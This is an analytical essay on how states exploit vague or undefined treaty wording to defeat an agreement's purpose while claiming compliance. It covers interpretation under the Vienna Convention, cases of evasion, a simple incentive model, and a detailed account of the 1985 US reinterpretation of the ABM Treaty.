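# Vague wording in international agreements as a way to defect while claiming compliance: arms control precedents and US–China statements on AI

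## How can a state defect from an agreement without breaking its words?

International agreements often depend on terms that the parties never define, either because the negotiators could not agree on a definition or because nobody saw the need for one. Each government later interprets these terms for itself, so it can do what the agreement exists to prevent and still claim compliance. Arms control has a long record of such disputes. The best documented is the American reinterpretation of a missile defence treaty in 1985. The problem now also arises with artificial intelligence, because the United States and China have made statements that use phrases such as "human control" without defining them.

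In a hypothetical case, two neighbours, Norland and Sudland, sign a treaty to reduce the danger of a surprise attack. Each promises to keep "heavy weapons" at least 50 kilometres from their common border, but the treaty does not define the term. A year later, Norland places 40 rocket launchers 10 kilometres from the border, mounted on ordinary trucks and each weighing less than a loaded grain truck. Sudland protests that the rockets could destroy its nearest city in minutes. Norland replies that "heavy" refers to weight, so the term covers tanks but not trucks, and that it has complied with the treaty as written.

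If Norland had sent tanks to the border, that would have been a violation, meaning conduct that no defensible reading of the agreement permits. No sensible reader could leave a sixty-tonne tank out of "heavy weapons". Norland's claim that its launchers are not "heavy weapons" is strained, but a competent lawyer could defend it, even though the launchers bring back the danger of surprise attack. This is compliant defection, meaning conduct that defeats the purpose of an agreement but fits a defensible reading of its words.

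Norland may also have acted in good faith. Its army may always have sorted its weapons by weight, and its negotiators may have assumed that Sudland's army did the same. In that case the two governments honestly disagree, each believing that both sides accepted its reading. The launchers would be in the same place whether Norland was defecting or had made an honest mistake. The two cases differ in what Norland's officials knew and wanted, which Sudland cannot see.

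### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

"Heavy weapons" is a bad phrase because it is both ambiguous and vague. An ambiguous phrase has two or more distinct meanings, and here a weapon can be heavy in weight or in destructive power. A vague term has no clear boundary even within a single meaning, so some cases are unclear. If both governments agree to go by weight, they remove the ambiguity, and a tank is covered while a rifle is not. But a fourteen-tonne armoured car could still be classed either way unless they also set a figure, such as twenty tonnes.

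A state can also exploit what a treaty leaves out. If Norland stations long-range missiles sixty kilometres back, they can fire over the whole strip. The treaty contains nothing about weapons outside the strip, and international lawyers generally presume that a state may do what no rule forbids, so Norland can justify the missiles without stretching the meaning of any word.

Broad wording, unlike vague wording, does not necessarily help a state cheat. The phrase "any weapon able to hit a target thirty kilometres away" covers many kinds of weapons, including ones not yet invented, but leaves few doubtful cases.

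### How international law reads an undefined term

The main legal rules that apply when a state defects from a treaty without breaking its words are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, in force since 1980. Article 26 obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith, and Articles 31 to 33 govern interpretation.

Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Soldiers speak of "heavy rocket artillery", which slightly supports Sudland's reading. Context includes the rest of the text, the preamble, the annexes and any side agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. If an annex on inspections lists rocket launchers next to tanks, Norland's reading is harder to defend. The treaty's purpose also counts against that reading, since the preamble mentions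 surprise attack.

The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and practice, but practice counts in this way only if it establishes that the parties agree on the meaning. Norland therefore cannot prove its reading by parking launchers at the border year after year. There would be evidence for that reading if Sudland had parked launchers there too and neither side had complained. A party can also claim a special meaning for a term, but it must establish that the parties intended one, so Norland's private military classification is weak evidence unless Sudland shared it.

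After applying Article 31, an interpreter may use the negotiating record under Article 32 to confirm the resulting reading, or to settle the meaning if it is still ambiguous or obscure, or if the result is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. Countries differ in how strictly they follow that order. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes note in *On Compliance* (1993) that lawyers in the United States turn to the negotiating history much more freely.

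Differences between translations can also give a state room to defect. Suppose that Norland's word for "heavy" refers only to weight, while Sudland's word also means "powerful". Under Article 33, both texts carry equal authority unless the parties chose one to prevail, and the interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same in each. If a difference remains after all the earlier steps, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, with regard to the treaty's object and purpose. This problem occurs in real treaties. Hansen-Lohrey's *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* gives the example of "public order", which has different meanings in English, French and Arabic.

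Norland would probably lose under these rules. Article 31 requires the words to be read in light of the treaty's purpose, so a reading that defeats the purpose starts at a disadvantage. But usually nobody has the authority to apply the rules. International tribunals can settle such a dispute if the states consent, but Chayes and Chayes point out that compulsory settlement is not generally available. Without it, a state that is not acting in bad faith may keep to its position and try to persuade the others. Norland and Sudland then reach different judgments about Norland's conduct, and third countries decide whom to believe.

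A few agreements let a standing body decide whether a state has complied. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has explicit authority to find that a state has not complied. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* records that the board used this authority against Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993.

Where no such body exists, a state can change a rule by arguing about it. Duroy's *When intelligence accountability backfires* studies liberal democracies whose intelligence practices had become public. These states went from keeping the practices secret to justifying them legally, and Duroy argues that they used the resulting debates to reshape the rules to fit their preferred policies.

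### When the promise is only political

Norland and Sudland signed a treaty, but many promises between governments, including most joint statements, are political commitments, which are public promises that are not legally binding. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on them, and the chair of its drafting committee presented the first five draft conclusions in June 2026. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife 2026) explains that the draft covers written agreements between states or international organisations that do not, as such, create rights or obligations under international law. Whether a text is binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause declaring that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show their intention, although other provisions may contradict it. A title such as "memorandum of understanding"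 does not settle the matter.

If the promise about heavy weapons were only political, Sudland could not accuse Norland of breaching a treaty, and the duty under Article 26 to perform treaties in good faith would not apply. Sudland could also drop its own half of the bargain at any time, whereas a party to a treaty needs a legal ground to suspend it, such as a serious breach by the other side.

The wording still matters, though, because the remaining penalty is the opinion of other governments and the public, and Norland can defend itself there by pointing to the words. Political texts can also have some legal use. Fife reports that some committee members stressed that an agreement need not be binding to count as later practice in interpreting a treaty. So if the two states had a binding treaty that left "heavy" undefined, a non-binding joint statement on its meaning could help fill the gap.

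### Bad faith and honest confusion

Scholars of international relations have tended to classify conduct as either compliance or violation, which groups Norland's launchers with honest obedience. In *Evading international law*, Zoltán Búzás (2017) distinguishes the letter of a rule from its purpose. A state can comply with both, violate both, or violate only the letter, as when a government tries to serve the purpose but its whaling ships lose radio contact in a storm and keep hunting after the season ends. Búzás calls it evasion when a state keeps to the letter but defeats the purpose in order to shrink an obligation it finds inconvenient. Evasion in this sense is compliant defection where bad faith has been established.

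One of his clear examples is Britain's response to the growing number of Czech citizens, most of them Roma, who sought asylum there in the late 1990s. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside the country of their nationality. In 2001 Britain arranged with the Czech government to post immigration officers at Prague airport, where they turned back likely asylum seekers before they could board. Those people were still in the Czech Republic, so on a literal reading the Convention did not cover them, and British courts accepted that reading.

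Japanese whaling shows how much a state's freedom to exploit a vague exemption depends on who decides what the exemption means. Member states of the whaling convention voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial hunting, but the convention lets each government issue permits "for purposes of scientific research". Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987, right after the moratorium took effect. That programme and its successor killed more than 10,000 whales, and the successor produced two peer-reviewed papers. Other states passed over thirty critical resolutions without stopping the whaling. Japan accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 2007, and Australia sued in 2010. In 2014 the court interpreted the exemption in light of the convention's purpose, a reading the wording had always allowed, and ordered Japan to end the successor programme.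 In October 2015 Japan excluded whaling disputes from the court's jurisdiction.

Precise wording does not always prevent evasion, as Búzás shows with a case from banking. A 1988 international accord required banks to hold capital against credit guarantees that ran for longer than a year. Because the limit was clear, banks knew exactly how to stay under it, and they issued 364-day guarantees that they renewed repeatedly. Búzás treats such behaviour as evidence of intent to get around the rule, because it makes little sense otherwise. He also draws on what officials say, more often in private than in public. His cases show that evasion happens in quite different fields, but they cannot show how common it is, because he chose them to illustrate the idea.

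Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom violate a treaty on purpose, and that ambiguity, in which they include vagueness, is a common reason why conduct looks like a breach when nobody intended one. Language is imprecise, and drafters cannot foresee every application. Negotiators who cannot resolve an issue sometimes choose wording that each side can interpret its own way. Where the wording is unclear, even a neutral observer often cannot say whether a state has complied. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, and Chayes and Chayes judge all but one of the alleged violations contestable in this sense.

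The ABM Treaty, the 1972 US–Soviet treaty limiting defences against long-range ballistic missiles, allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory. "Periphery" is a vague word. The Soviet Union first built radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, where it was debatable whether they complied, and the United States did not react. It then built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought that the earlier American silence had encouraged it. The United States also tested limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work, despite having promised in another agreement not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. Chayes and Chayes think that both governments expected some of this from each other.

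They acknowledge that nobody can measure the general level of compliance and that their presumption of good faith is a working assumption. They also grant in a footnote that real disputes often involve some honest disagreement and some evasion. The main reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They compare states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose treaties that require little of them and then comply. The objection seems even stronger for vague promises, since a promise that almost any conduct satisfies will have an excellent compliance record.

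Sudland still has to decide what to make of the forty launchers. It might check whether Norland held its narrow reading of "heavy" before buying them. It might also ask whether Norland would accept Sudland's launchers at the same distance. If so, that would be decent evidence of good faith, but not proof, because Norland may expect to gain more from the exchange.

### What an undefined term is worth to a cheat

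Suppose a state gains *g* from a disputed act and loses *L* if others treat the act as a breach, which they do with probability *p*. Its average net gain is *g* − *pL*, so it has an incentive to act whenever *p* is below *g*/*L*.

With *g* = 10 and *L* = 40, if Norland sends tanks and there is an 80% chance that others treat this as a breach, it gains 10 and loses 32 on average, for a net loss of 22. If it sends launchers and the chance is only 10%, it gains 10 and loses 4 on average, for a net gain of 6. Norland breaks even at *p* = 0.25. The numbers are invented, but the gain and the penalty are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the wording.

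*p* is the chance that others notice the act multiplied by the chance that they then agree it is a breach. Suppose Sudland's satellites have an 80% chance of spotting either tanks or launchers. Everyone who sees tanks calls them a breach, so *p* is 0.8 for tanks. Others side with Sudland about launchers only one time in eight, so *p* is 0.1 for launchers. Perfect satellites would raise *p* for launchers only to 0.125, and Norland would still gain 5. Búzás similarly warns that stronger monitoring and enforcement may do little against evasion.

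France is a real case of a government lowering *p*. In 2010 a leaked interior ministry memo ordered French officials to prioritize Roma in evictions and expulsions, and the European Commission threatened to take France to court. France dropped the references to Roma and used other means, including paying 300 euros to each adult who left "voluntarily". The Commission then suspended its legal action. According to Búzás, most of the later removals went unchallenged or were upheld by French courts. Criticism from the Pope, the European Parliament and human rights groups did not stop the removals, although Búzás thinks evasion generally protects governments less from shaming than from courts.

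The size of *L* also matters. Chayes and Chayes argue that without a treaty, the United States would have answered a Soviet missile defence system with a suitable military or political move, whereas the same system built in breach of the ABM Treaty would have brought hostility across the board. That extra hostility is the part of *L* that a defensible reading helps a state avoid. If a promise is only political and *L* drops to 20, the break-even point rises to 0.5, so Norland expects to gain from cheating as long as the chance that others call it a breach is below one half.

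To make up for a low *p*, Sudland would need a harsher penalty. Downs and colleagues hold that a punishment deters when the offender loses at least as much from it as the offence could gain. With *p* at 0.1, offsetting a gain of 10 would take a penalty of 100 instead of 10. They also show that more ambitious agreements need more punishment. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37%. Retaliation in that model follows every defection. If vague wording makes retaliation uncertain, the same threats should sustain only smaller cuts.

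Vague wording also harms honest states. Suppose that Sudland wants to send a few light armoured cars to a border exercise, which it sincerely believes the treaty allows and which is worth 2 to it. If the treaty set a limit of twenty tonnes, the risk of a false accusation that others believed might be 1%, for an average loss of 0.4, and Sudland would go ahead. With "heavy weapons" undefined, the risk might be 10%. The average loss is then 4, so Sudland must either give up something it had a right to do or accept an average loss greater than the benefit. Norland can also use the vague term to accuse Sudland over the armoured cars whenever Sudland brings up the launchers. Third countries that hear both complaints and cannot tell which is sound may well discount both, which lowers *p* further for whichever state is really cheating.

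## How did the United States reinterpret the ABM Treaty in 1985, and what came of it?

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed weapons tests that American governments had treated as forbidden since 1972. Nobody had amended the treaty, and the Soviet Union had not agreed to a new meaning. The episode is unusually easy to follow because the administration released much of the negotiating record during the dispute, and the State Department has since published formerly secret memoranda by the officials involved.

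### The treaty's bargain

The treaty rested on the idea that both countries would be safer if neither could defend itself against missiles. Each deterred the other because it could survive a first strike and still destroy its attacker. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) explains that a working defence could have removed that deterrent. Defences also fed the arms race. The United States decided to put several warheads on each missile partly because of a Soviet defensive system of the 1960s. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, from the National Security Archive, notes that more warheads would in turn have created pressure for more defensive sites.

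In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their national territory against ballistic missiles. Each could keep two sites with at most 100 interceptors per site (a 1974 protocol cut this to one site). If the treaty had banned only deployment, a country could have finished testing a nationwide defence and then built it before the other side had time to respond. The treaty therefore also restricted development and testing, most severely for mobile and space-based systems, which cannot be confined to one site. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

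On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) researched lasers, particle beams and small rockets, many of them to be based in orbit, that could destroy missiles soon after launch, in mid-flight or as they came down. The treaty did not limit research, but it plainly banned a nationwide shield. The dispute was over the stage in between, building and testing space weapons.

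### The three texts

Article II defines an ABM system as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or parts of them in flight. After a comma, the definition continues with "currently consisting of" and lists three components: interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

In Article V, each side agrees "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. Article III bans all deployment except of certain interceptors, launchers and radars at fixed sites on land.

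The third text is Agreed Statement D. Agreed statements are interpretations that the parties adopt together and attach to a treaty. The heads of the two delegations initialled seven of them on the day of signature, and *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces them. Statement D covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone creates such systems, the parties must discuss and agree specific limits on them. The stated aim is to ensure that neither side deploys more than Article III allows.

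On the narrow reading, Article V covers every mobile or space-based system, whatever its technology. On the broad reading, it covers only the technology of 1972, so the United States could develop and test a laser in space but could not deploy one without Soviet agreement. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, points out that the two camps agreed about most of the treaty but disagreed about one kind of weapon, the last in this table.

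| Type of system | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Development and testing; limited deployment | Same |
| Mobile or in space, 1972 technology | Research only | Same |
| Fixed on land, new technology | Development and testing; deployment only after agreement | Same |
| Mobile or in space, new technology | Research only | Development and testing; deployment only after agreement |

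### Sofaer's argument from the text

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former federal judge, made the official case for the broad reading. His main opponents were Sam Nunn, Raymond Garthoff and John Rhinelander. Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published three reports on the question in March 1987. Garthoff and Rhinelander had helped negotiate the treaty, Garthoff by working out the wording of Article II with the Soviets and Rhinelander as the American delegation's legal adviser.

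Sofaer argued that the list in Article II was part of the definition. On his reading, an ABM system must both stop missiles and consist of the kinds of parts that existed in 1972. A laser in orbit stops missiles but contains no interceptor, launcher or radar, so by this reasoning it is not an "ABM system" and Article V does not apply to it.

Rhinelander answered that "currently" would be a pointless word unless the parts of an ABM system could change. Harbour adds that a participial phrase after a comma gives further information about a thing and does not narrow the class. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, found Article II ambiguous and thought that drafters who wanted to cover new technology could simply have written "including". He still concluded that the text probably favoured the narrow reading, because a treaty of unlimited duration, meant to help end the arms race, could hardly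 do so if it covered only old equipment.

Agreed Statement D provides a better textual reason to reject the broad reading. It refers to devices based on other physical principles as "ABM systems" with "components". If those words meant only 1972 technology, Statement D would describe something that by definition could not exist. A defender of the broad reading could reply that the terms have a wider meaning in Statement D than in the rest of the treaty, but nothing in the wording indicates this.

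Sofaer's best argument from the text drew the opposite conclusion from Statement D. If "ABM systems" includes lasers, then Article III, which forbids all deployment except of listed equipment, already bans deploying them, and Statement D is redundant. Lawyers try not to read a clause in a way that makes it redundant. On the broad reading, Statement D has a purpose because it is the treaty's only limit on new technology, and it limits deployment. It also contains the word "created", and one can hardly create a weapon without developing and testing it.

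The critics had several answers. Statement D begins by referring to Article III, which covers fixed sites on land. Both readings let a country develop and test new technology at such sites, so engineers could "create" a system there without breaching Article V. Statement D also gave a rough test for which new devices were restricted. A device that could replace a radar was a component, while one that only helped a radar was what the negotiators called an "adjunct" and was not restricted. Finally, the negotiators settled Statement D before they settled the final text of Article III, so it was not redundant when they wrote it. The order of drafting is probably the most important answer because it explains how the overlap arose.

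The Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also argued that all of Article V was about missiles. McConnell (1987), in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, placed their findings in the Congressional Record. The staff pointed out that the article's second paragraph restricts launchers that reload rapidly but does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously. That paragraph is a rule about launchers, however, so its omission of lasers is little evidence that the rest of the article excludes them. Harbour accepts that provisions naming particular devices cover only those devices, but the main ban in Article V names none.

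### The negotiating record

Sofaer relied most on the secret record of the talks. He argued that Soviet negotiators had repeatedly refused to limit future systems, and that the United States should not hold itself to a promise the other side had never made.

Nunn read the same papers and reached the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 1971 President Nixon had instructed the American delegation to seek a ban on all mobile systems, whatever their technology, while protecting tests of fixed-site lasers, on which the United States had a secret programme. On 17 August the Americans proposed a text that covered interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices" with the same functions. The Soviet negotiators asked how anyone could limit devices without specifying them. In September one of them, Viktor Karpov, proposed the general phrase "ABM systems and their components" instead. His American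 counterpart, Sidney Graybeal, asked on 15 September whether this meant any type of present or future component, and Karpov agreed that it did. Sofaer suggested that Karpov might have been thinking only of better radars and faster interceptors, but nothing else in the record supports that, and it is hard to reconcile with "any type".

In December Garthoff proposed to define an ABM system by its function and then list the existing parts. Oleg Grinevsky of the Soviet delegation asked for a connecting phrase such as "consisting of". Garthoff reminded him that both sides expected future systems, and suggested "currently consisting of". Grinevsky returned the next day with his delegation's consent, and he and a colleague confided that some members had strongly objected. Their objection is hard to explain unless they saw that "currently" widened the definition. Sofaer left these remarks out of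 his analyses.

The Republican staff findings that McConnell published include the reply that Garthoff had assured the Soviet side the negotiators would settle any limits on future systems elsewhere. Garthoff did say this, because Article II contains only definitions. But every Soviet objection to the August proposals concerned the ban on deploying new technology at fixed sites, which Statement D later dealt with, and not the ban on mobile systems. In 1987 Sofaer conceded that both sides believed Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of new-technology devices. If so, "ABM systems" includes such devices in those three articles, and Sofaer had no good reason to give the same words a narrower meaning in Article V.

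The record is limited as evidence because it consists largely of American cables and notes, which the Soviet side never approved. One senior American negotiator, Paul Nitze, also later adopted the broad reading. In *Broad Interpretation*, in March 1987, he told Secretary of State George Shultz that the United States had tried and failed to ban all substitutes for the listed components, and that Statement D was the compromise. He also relayed an old complaint that the United States should not accept interpretations that the Soviet government did not consider binding on itself. But Nitze had defended the narrow reading in 1972, in letters of 1977 and in speeches as late as May 1985, and every other senior American negotiator continued to defend it.

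Rhinelander also asked what the Soviet Union would have gained from the treaty under the broad reading. According to Irish, he told Congress that the Soviet strength in 1972 was building existing systems in large numbers, while the American strength was inventing new ones. Under that reading, the Soviet government would have permanently given up its own advantage and left the American one almost untouched.

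### What the Senate heard and how both governments behaved

During the Senate's hearings in 1972, Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, explained in a written answer about lasers that the treaty prohibited the development and testing of space-based systems and left lasers unrestricted only at fixed sites on land. The Pentagon's head of research and the acting chief of staff of the army said the same in their testimony. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, objected because it would prevent the testing of a laser in space.

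Sofaer first claimed that the Senate record supported the broad reading. His early studies had omitted Laird's answer. When critics pointed to this and other gaps, he withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff. He then argued that a president need not follow what officials had told the Senate unless their explanations met strict conditions. The explanations senators heard in 1972 were good evidence of what the American government thought it had signed, though they could not bind the Soviet Union.

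Later practice also supported the narrow reading. The president's annual arms control statements to Congress for fiscal years 1979 to 1985 applied the ban on space-based testing to new technologies. On the Soviet side, Karpov remarked in 1976 that the word "currently" suited the ABM Treaty because of its unlimited duration. A Soviet general applied Article V to lasers and beam weapons in April 1983, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, did so at length in *Pravda* on 4 June 1985, before Sofaer had begun his study. Sofaer nevertheless wrote in 1987 that the Soviet government began stating the narrow reading only after the American announcement.

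Supporters of the broad reading could cite one Soviet statement against these. In 1972 the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, said that the treaty placed no limits on research and experimental work. But he did not mention new technology or weapons in space, and both readings allow experiments at fixed sites. Under the Vienna Convention, practice helps to settle a treaty's meaning when it shows that the parties agree, and American and Soviet statements matched for over a decade. The evidence consists mostly of statements because neither country yet had a laser weapon ready to test in orbit.

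### From a television interview to a compromise

The idea was circulating before Sofaer took it up. In April 1985 the Heritage Foundation called the treaty's text ambiguous about new technology in *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, but conceded that remarks by American officials supported a more restrictive view. Irish reports that, within the government, the reinterpretation came from the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence.

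Sofaer completed his own study in two and a half weeks. He consulted only one of the American negotiators, Nitze, who by then advised Reagan and Shultz on arms control. An interagency group discussed the study on 4 October. Irish writes that the group adopted the new reading, but Nitze thought it had made no definite decision. The source notes in the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* list handwritten notes of the meeting but no minutes.

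Two days later Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of weapons based on new physical concepts and restricted only their deployment.

On 7 October, Nitze warned McFarlane in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the administration had been giving Congress and the allies the narrow reading until the day before. He thought the law ambiguous and described two camps of lawyers, but his objections were mainly practical. The administration planned to spend $26 billion on SDI over five years, all of it on work that fitted the narrow reading. He argued that adopting a broader reading would start a quarrel with Congress, the allies and the Soviet Union over a freedom that nobody would need for some time. It could also weaken the American complaint about the Soviet radar at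 Krasnoyarsk, which depended on reading the treaty as a whole rather than sentence by sentence.

Reagan's senior advisers met on 11 October. The slides for the National Security Policy Group (1985) listed preserving the treaty among the allies' wishes. McFarlane explained in a briefing note for Reagan, *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group* (1985), that the new interpretation "came to light" while officials were exploring the boundaries of the SDI programme. Irish repeats an account in which Shultz subtly threatened to resign.

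The same day, Reagan signed the White House directive *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). He called a broader interpretation "fully justified" but said the question was "moot" because SDI would keep to a plan that already respected the narrow reading, as long as that plan received enough support. He also expected that the government might one day want to go further. Shultz announced the compromise on 14 October in response to criticism from NATO members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*.

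Nitze recorded that the State Department insisted on calling the broad reading "fully justified", while the Pentagon wanted to call it "the legally correct interpretation", which would have meant that the narrow reading was wrong. The State Department's phrase meant only that the broad reading was legally defensible.

No SDI project would go beyond research until the early 1990s. Irish argues that the administration raised the matter in 1985 because the Pentagon wanted to stop Reagan from reaffirming the narrow reading at his first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev that November. Just before the summit, a letter leaked in which Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, urged Reagan to reject any such agreement. The administration also used the broad reading to put pressure on Congress, warning in its arms control statement for 1986 that it would start to apply that reading unless Congress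 approved the SDI budget.

### The hybrid component dispute

Early in 1987 the Pentagon pressed Reagan to put the broad reading into practice. As an example, it gave Nitze a space test of a kinetic interceptor, a small rocket that destroys a missile by colliding with it. But the broad reading exempted only new kinds of device, and Article II lists interceptor missiles by name, so neither reading allowed anyone to test one in space.

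Pentagon lawyers looked for a way around Article V. The rocket found its target with infrared and ultraviolet sensors instead of radar. They argued that such guidance was an "other physical principle", which made the rocket a "hybrid component", part old and part new, and that the new part exempted the whole rocket. They considered the launcher exempt too, because it carried a new kind of sensor.

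Nitze told Shultz that the argument was weak at almost every step. The United States had been developing an infrared-guided interceptor when it signed the treaty, and nobody had then claimed that the guidance exempted it. If the rocket was not an ABM interceptor, it fell under Article VI, which forbids giving other missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles. The sensor sat on the launcher only for convenience. Some officials proposed to go further and exempt every part of any system that contained one new component. Nitze thought common sense suggested that the United States would not accept the Soviet Union fitting new guidance to Galosh, the interceptor that defended Moscow, and then ignoring most of the treaty's limits on it.

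Part of the problem was that the word "other" is ambiguous. It could mean other than the principles scientists understood in 1972, or other than those used in the listed components. The executive branch chose the second meaning, which exempts more.

By January 1988 officials had taken inconsistent positions, which Sofaer listed for Shultz in *Handling of Issues Related to SBKKVs*. The SDI office classed all kinetic interceptors as new technology, but its director, General James Abrahamson, had testified that the space-based ones were new and that a ground-based one, ERIS, was not. This distinction suited the programme because the United States could deploy a ground-based interceptor at its one permitted site only if it counted as old technology, and could test a space-based one only if it counted as new. Sofaer was undecided on a major point and concluded that the government had to discuss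 these issues with the Soviet side.

The hybrid argument arose under the broad reading, but the narrow reading had the same gap. Sofaer noted in *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the “Broad” View*, a memorandum of February 1987, that the treaty did not define a "component" based on new principles. Even on the narrow reading, Article V covered a new device in space only if it amounted to a component. The dispute over Article II was about an ambiguity between two distinct meanings, and resolving it in favor of the narrow reading still left the term "component" vague.

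The Pentagon made use of this in its Delta 180 experiment of 1986, in which one craft intercepted another in orbit. Nitze wrote that the designers had kept to the narrow reading. An orbiting target does not follow a missile's path, which made it easier to deny that the test was "in an ABM mode", another phrase the treaty left undefined. In April 1972 the American delegation had given examples of what it meant by the phrase, but *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* lists them as the American view only. The two governments did not agree on a definition until 1978.

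A planned test called Zenith Star went much further. It would have fired a space-based laser at rockets, and the laser would have been bright enough to destroy a rising missile hundreds of kilometres away. In 1988 the Pentagon judged the plan fully compliant, partly because the target rockets would accelerate downwards instead of upwards. That year Brent Scowcroft, soon to become national security adviser, proposed a simpler standard, which was whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union conduct the same test. Zenith Star never flew, but if it had, it would have been a clear case of compliant defection even under the narrow reading of the treaty.

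### The political outcome

In early 1987, leaks suggested that Reagan was about to adopt the broad reading in practice. Nunn warned him of a constitutional confrontation, published his reports and joined Senator Carl Levin in trying to deny money for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. After a long Republican filibuster, Congress passed a modified version of these spending limits late that year, and it renewed similar limits in later years. Harbour notes that a compromise kept the link between the limits and the treaty implicit. In 1988 the Senate also attached a condition on treaty interpretation to its approval of another arms control treaty. By then Sofaer described his role modestly, telling journalists that his job was to inform the president about "the scope of his discretion", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

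Akhromeyev called the reinterpretation "deliberate deceit". For nearly four years the Soviet government refused to conclude a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons unless the United States accepted the narrow reading. The Soviet position also hardened. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the events of March 1987, an American negotiator reported that the Soviet side now wanted to ban all testing of components and "elements" in space, and presented allowing even laboratory research on new technology as a concession. This went beyond the narrow reading, which did not restrict devices short of a component.

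At their summit in December 1987, the two governments reached an informal understanding about SDI. They agreed to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" without settling what it had meant then, so each could keep its own reading. *SDI and the Lawyers* treats this understanding as an important result of the meeting. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on an agreed interpretation before it would sign the treaty on long-range weapons, but it warned that it might leave that treaty if the United States violated the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty.

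President George H. W. Bush kept the broad reading as official policy, but the Clinton administration returned to the narrow one in 1993. President George W. Bush wanted to build a limited missile defence of the whole country, which neither reading permitted. In December 2001 he gave six months' notice of withdrawal, as the treaty allowed, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

No American test appears to have relied on the broad reading. The Pentagon had wanted to add an interceptor to the Delta 181 experiment, but the experiment went ahead without one. By then the spending limits restricted tests that depended on the broad reading, and they remained in force until shortly before the government abandoned that reading.

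### Defection, attempted defection or a legal dispute

Nobody carried out such a test, so the United States did not defect through the broad reading. It is harder to say whether officials were trying to defect or sincerely disagreed about the law, and the answer differs by official.

Sudland could ask whether Norland had held its reading of "heavy" before it bought the launchers. The same question counts against the United States. Before October 1985 no official American statement had directly supported the broad reading, and McFarlane's note shows that the reading emerged when officials were looking for how far SDI could go. Sofaer's omissions also favoured the conclusion the Pentagon wanted.

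Sudland could also ask whether Norland would accept the same conduct from its neighbour. The administration did better on this question. Irish reports that when someone asked Perle whether the Soviet Union was now free to develop and test exotic weapons too, he replied, "That's correct." But the concession gave up fairly little, because the Pentagon estimated that the United States led in the most promising kinds of laser.

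Some of the disagreement was honest. Nitze came to believe, though late, that the Soviet Union had never accepted the full ban. Sofaer showed that he would not approve just anything when he told White House staff in February 1987 that the legal work was incomplete and that finishing it, with proper consultation of Congress, would take about six months. The Pentagon's conduct looks worse. According to the State Department, its officials refused to discuss the details when Nitze asked which tests needed the broad reading and how the Pentagon would justify them.

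The episode is best described as an attempt at compliant defection by one part of the government, which the president endorsed in principle but did not carry out. The word "compliant" fits only if the broad reading was defensible. It was barely defensible on the text alone and very weak when weighed against the negotiating record, the Senate hearings and thirteen years of statements by both governments. A laser test in space would have come close to a plain violation. The secrecy of the negotiating record therefore helped the administration at first, because in 1985 outsiders such as Irish had to judge the reading without seeing the papers on which it supposedly rested.

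The treaty provided a joint commission for questions of interpretation, but the administration announced its view on television. No court stopped it, and most of the effective resistance came from within the United States. The negotiators were still alive and willing to testify, the 1972 hearings were mostly public, and Congress controlled the money. These facts made it very likely that others would treat a test as a breach (*p* in the Norland calculation). The loss *L* was also large, since it included the allies' goodwill and an arms reduction treaty that Reagan wanted.

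The United States had little to gain from the broad reading, however. The physicist Sidney Drell told Nitze in March 1987 that, for roughly the next decade, neither reading would delay the necessary SDI work. In his view, the Pentagon wanted its interceptor tests to impress officials and Congress. It is therefore unclear whether the same resistance would have held if a finished weapon had depended on the broad reading. In 2001, when the United States had much more to gain from escaping the treaty's limits, it withdrew openly.

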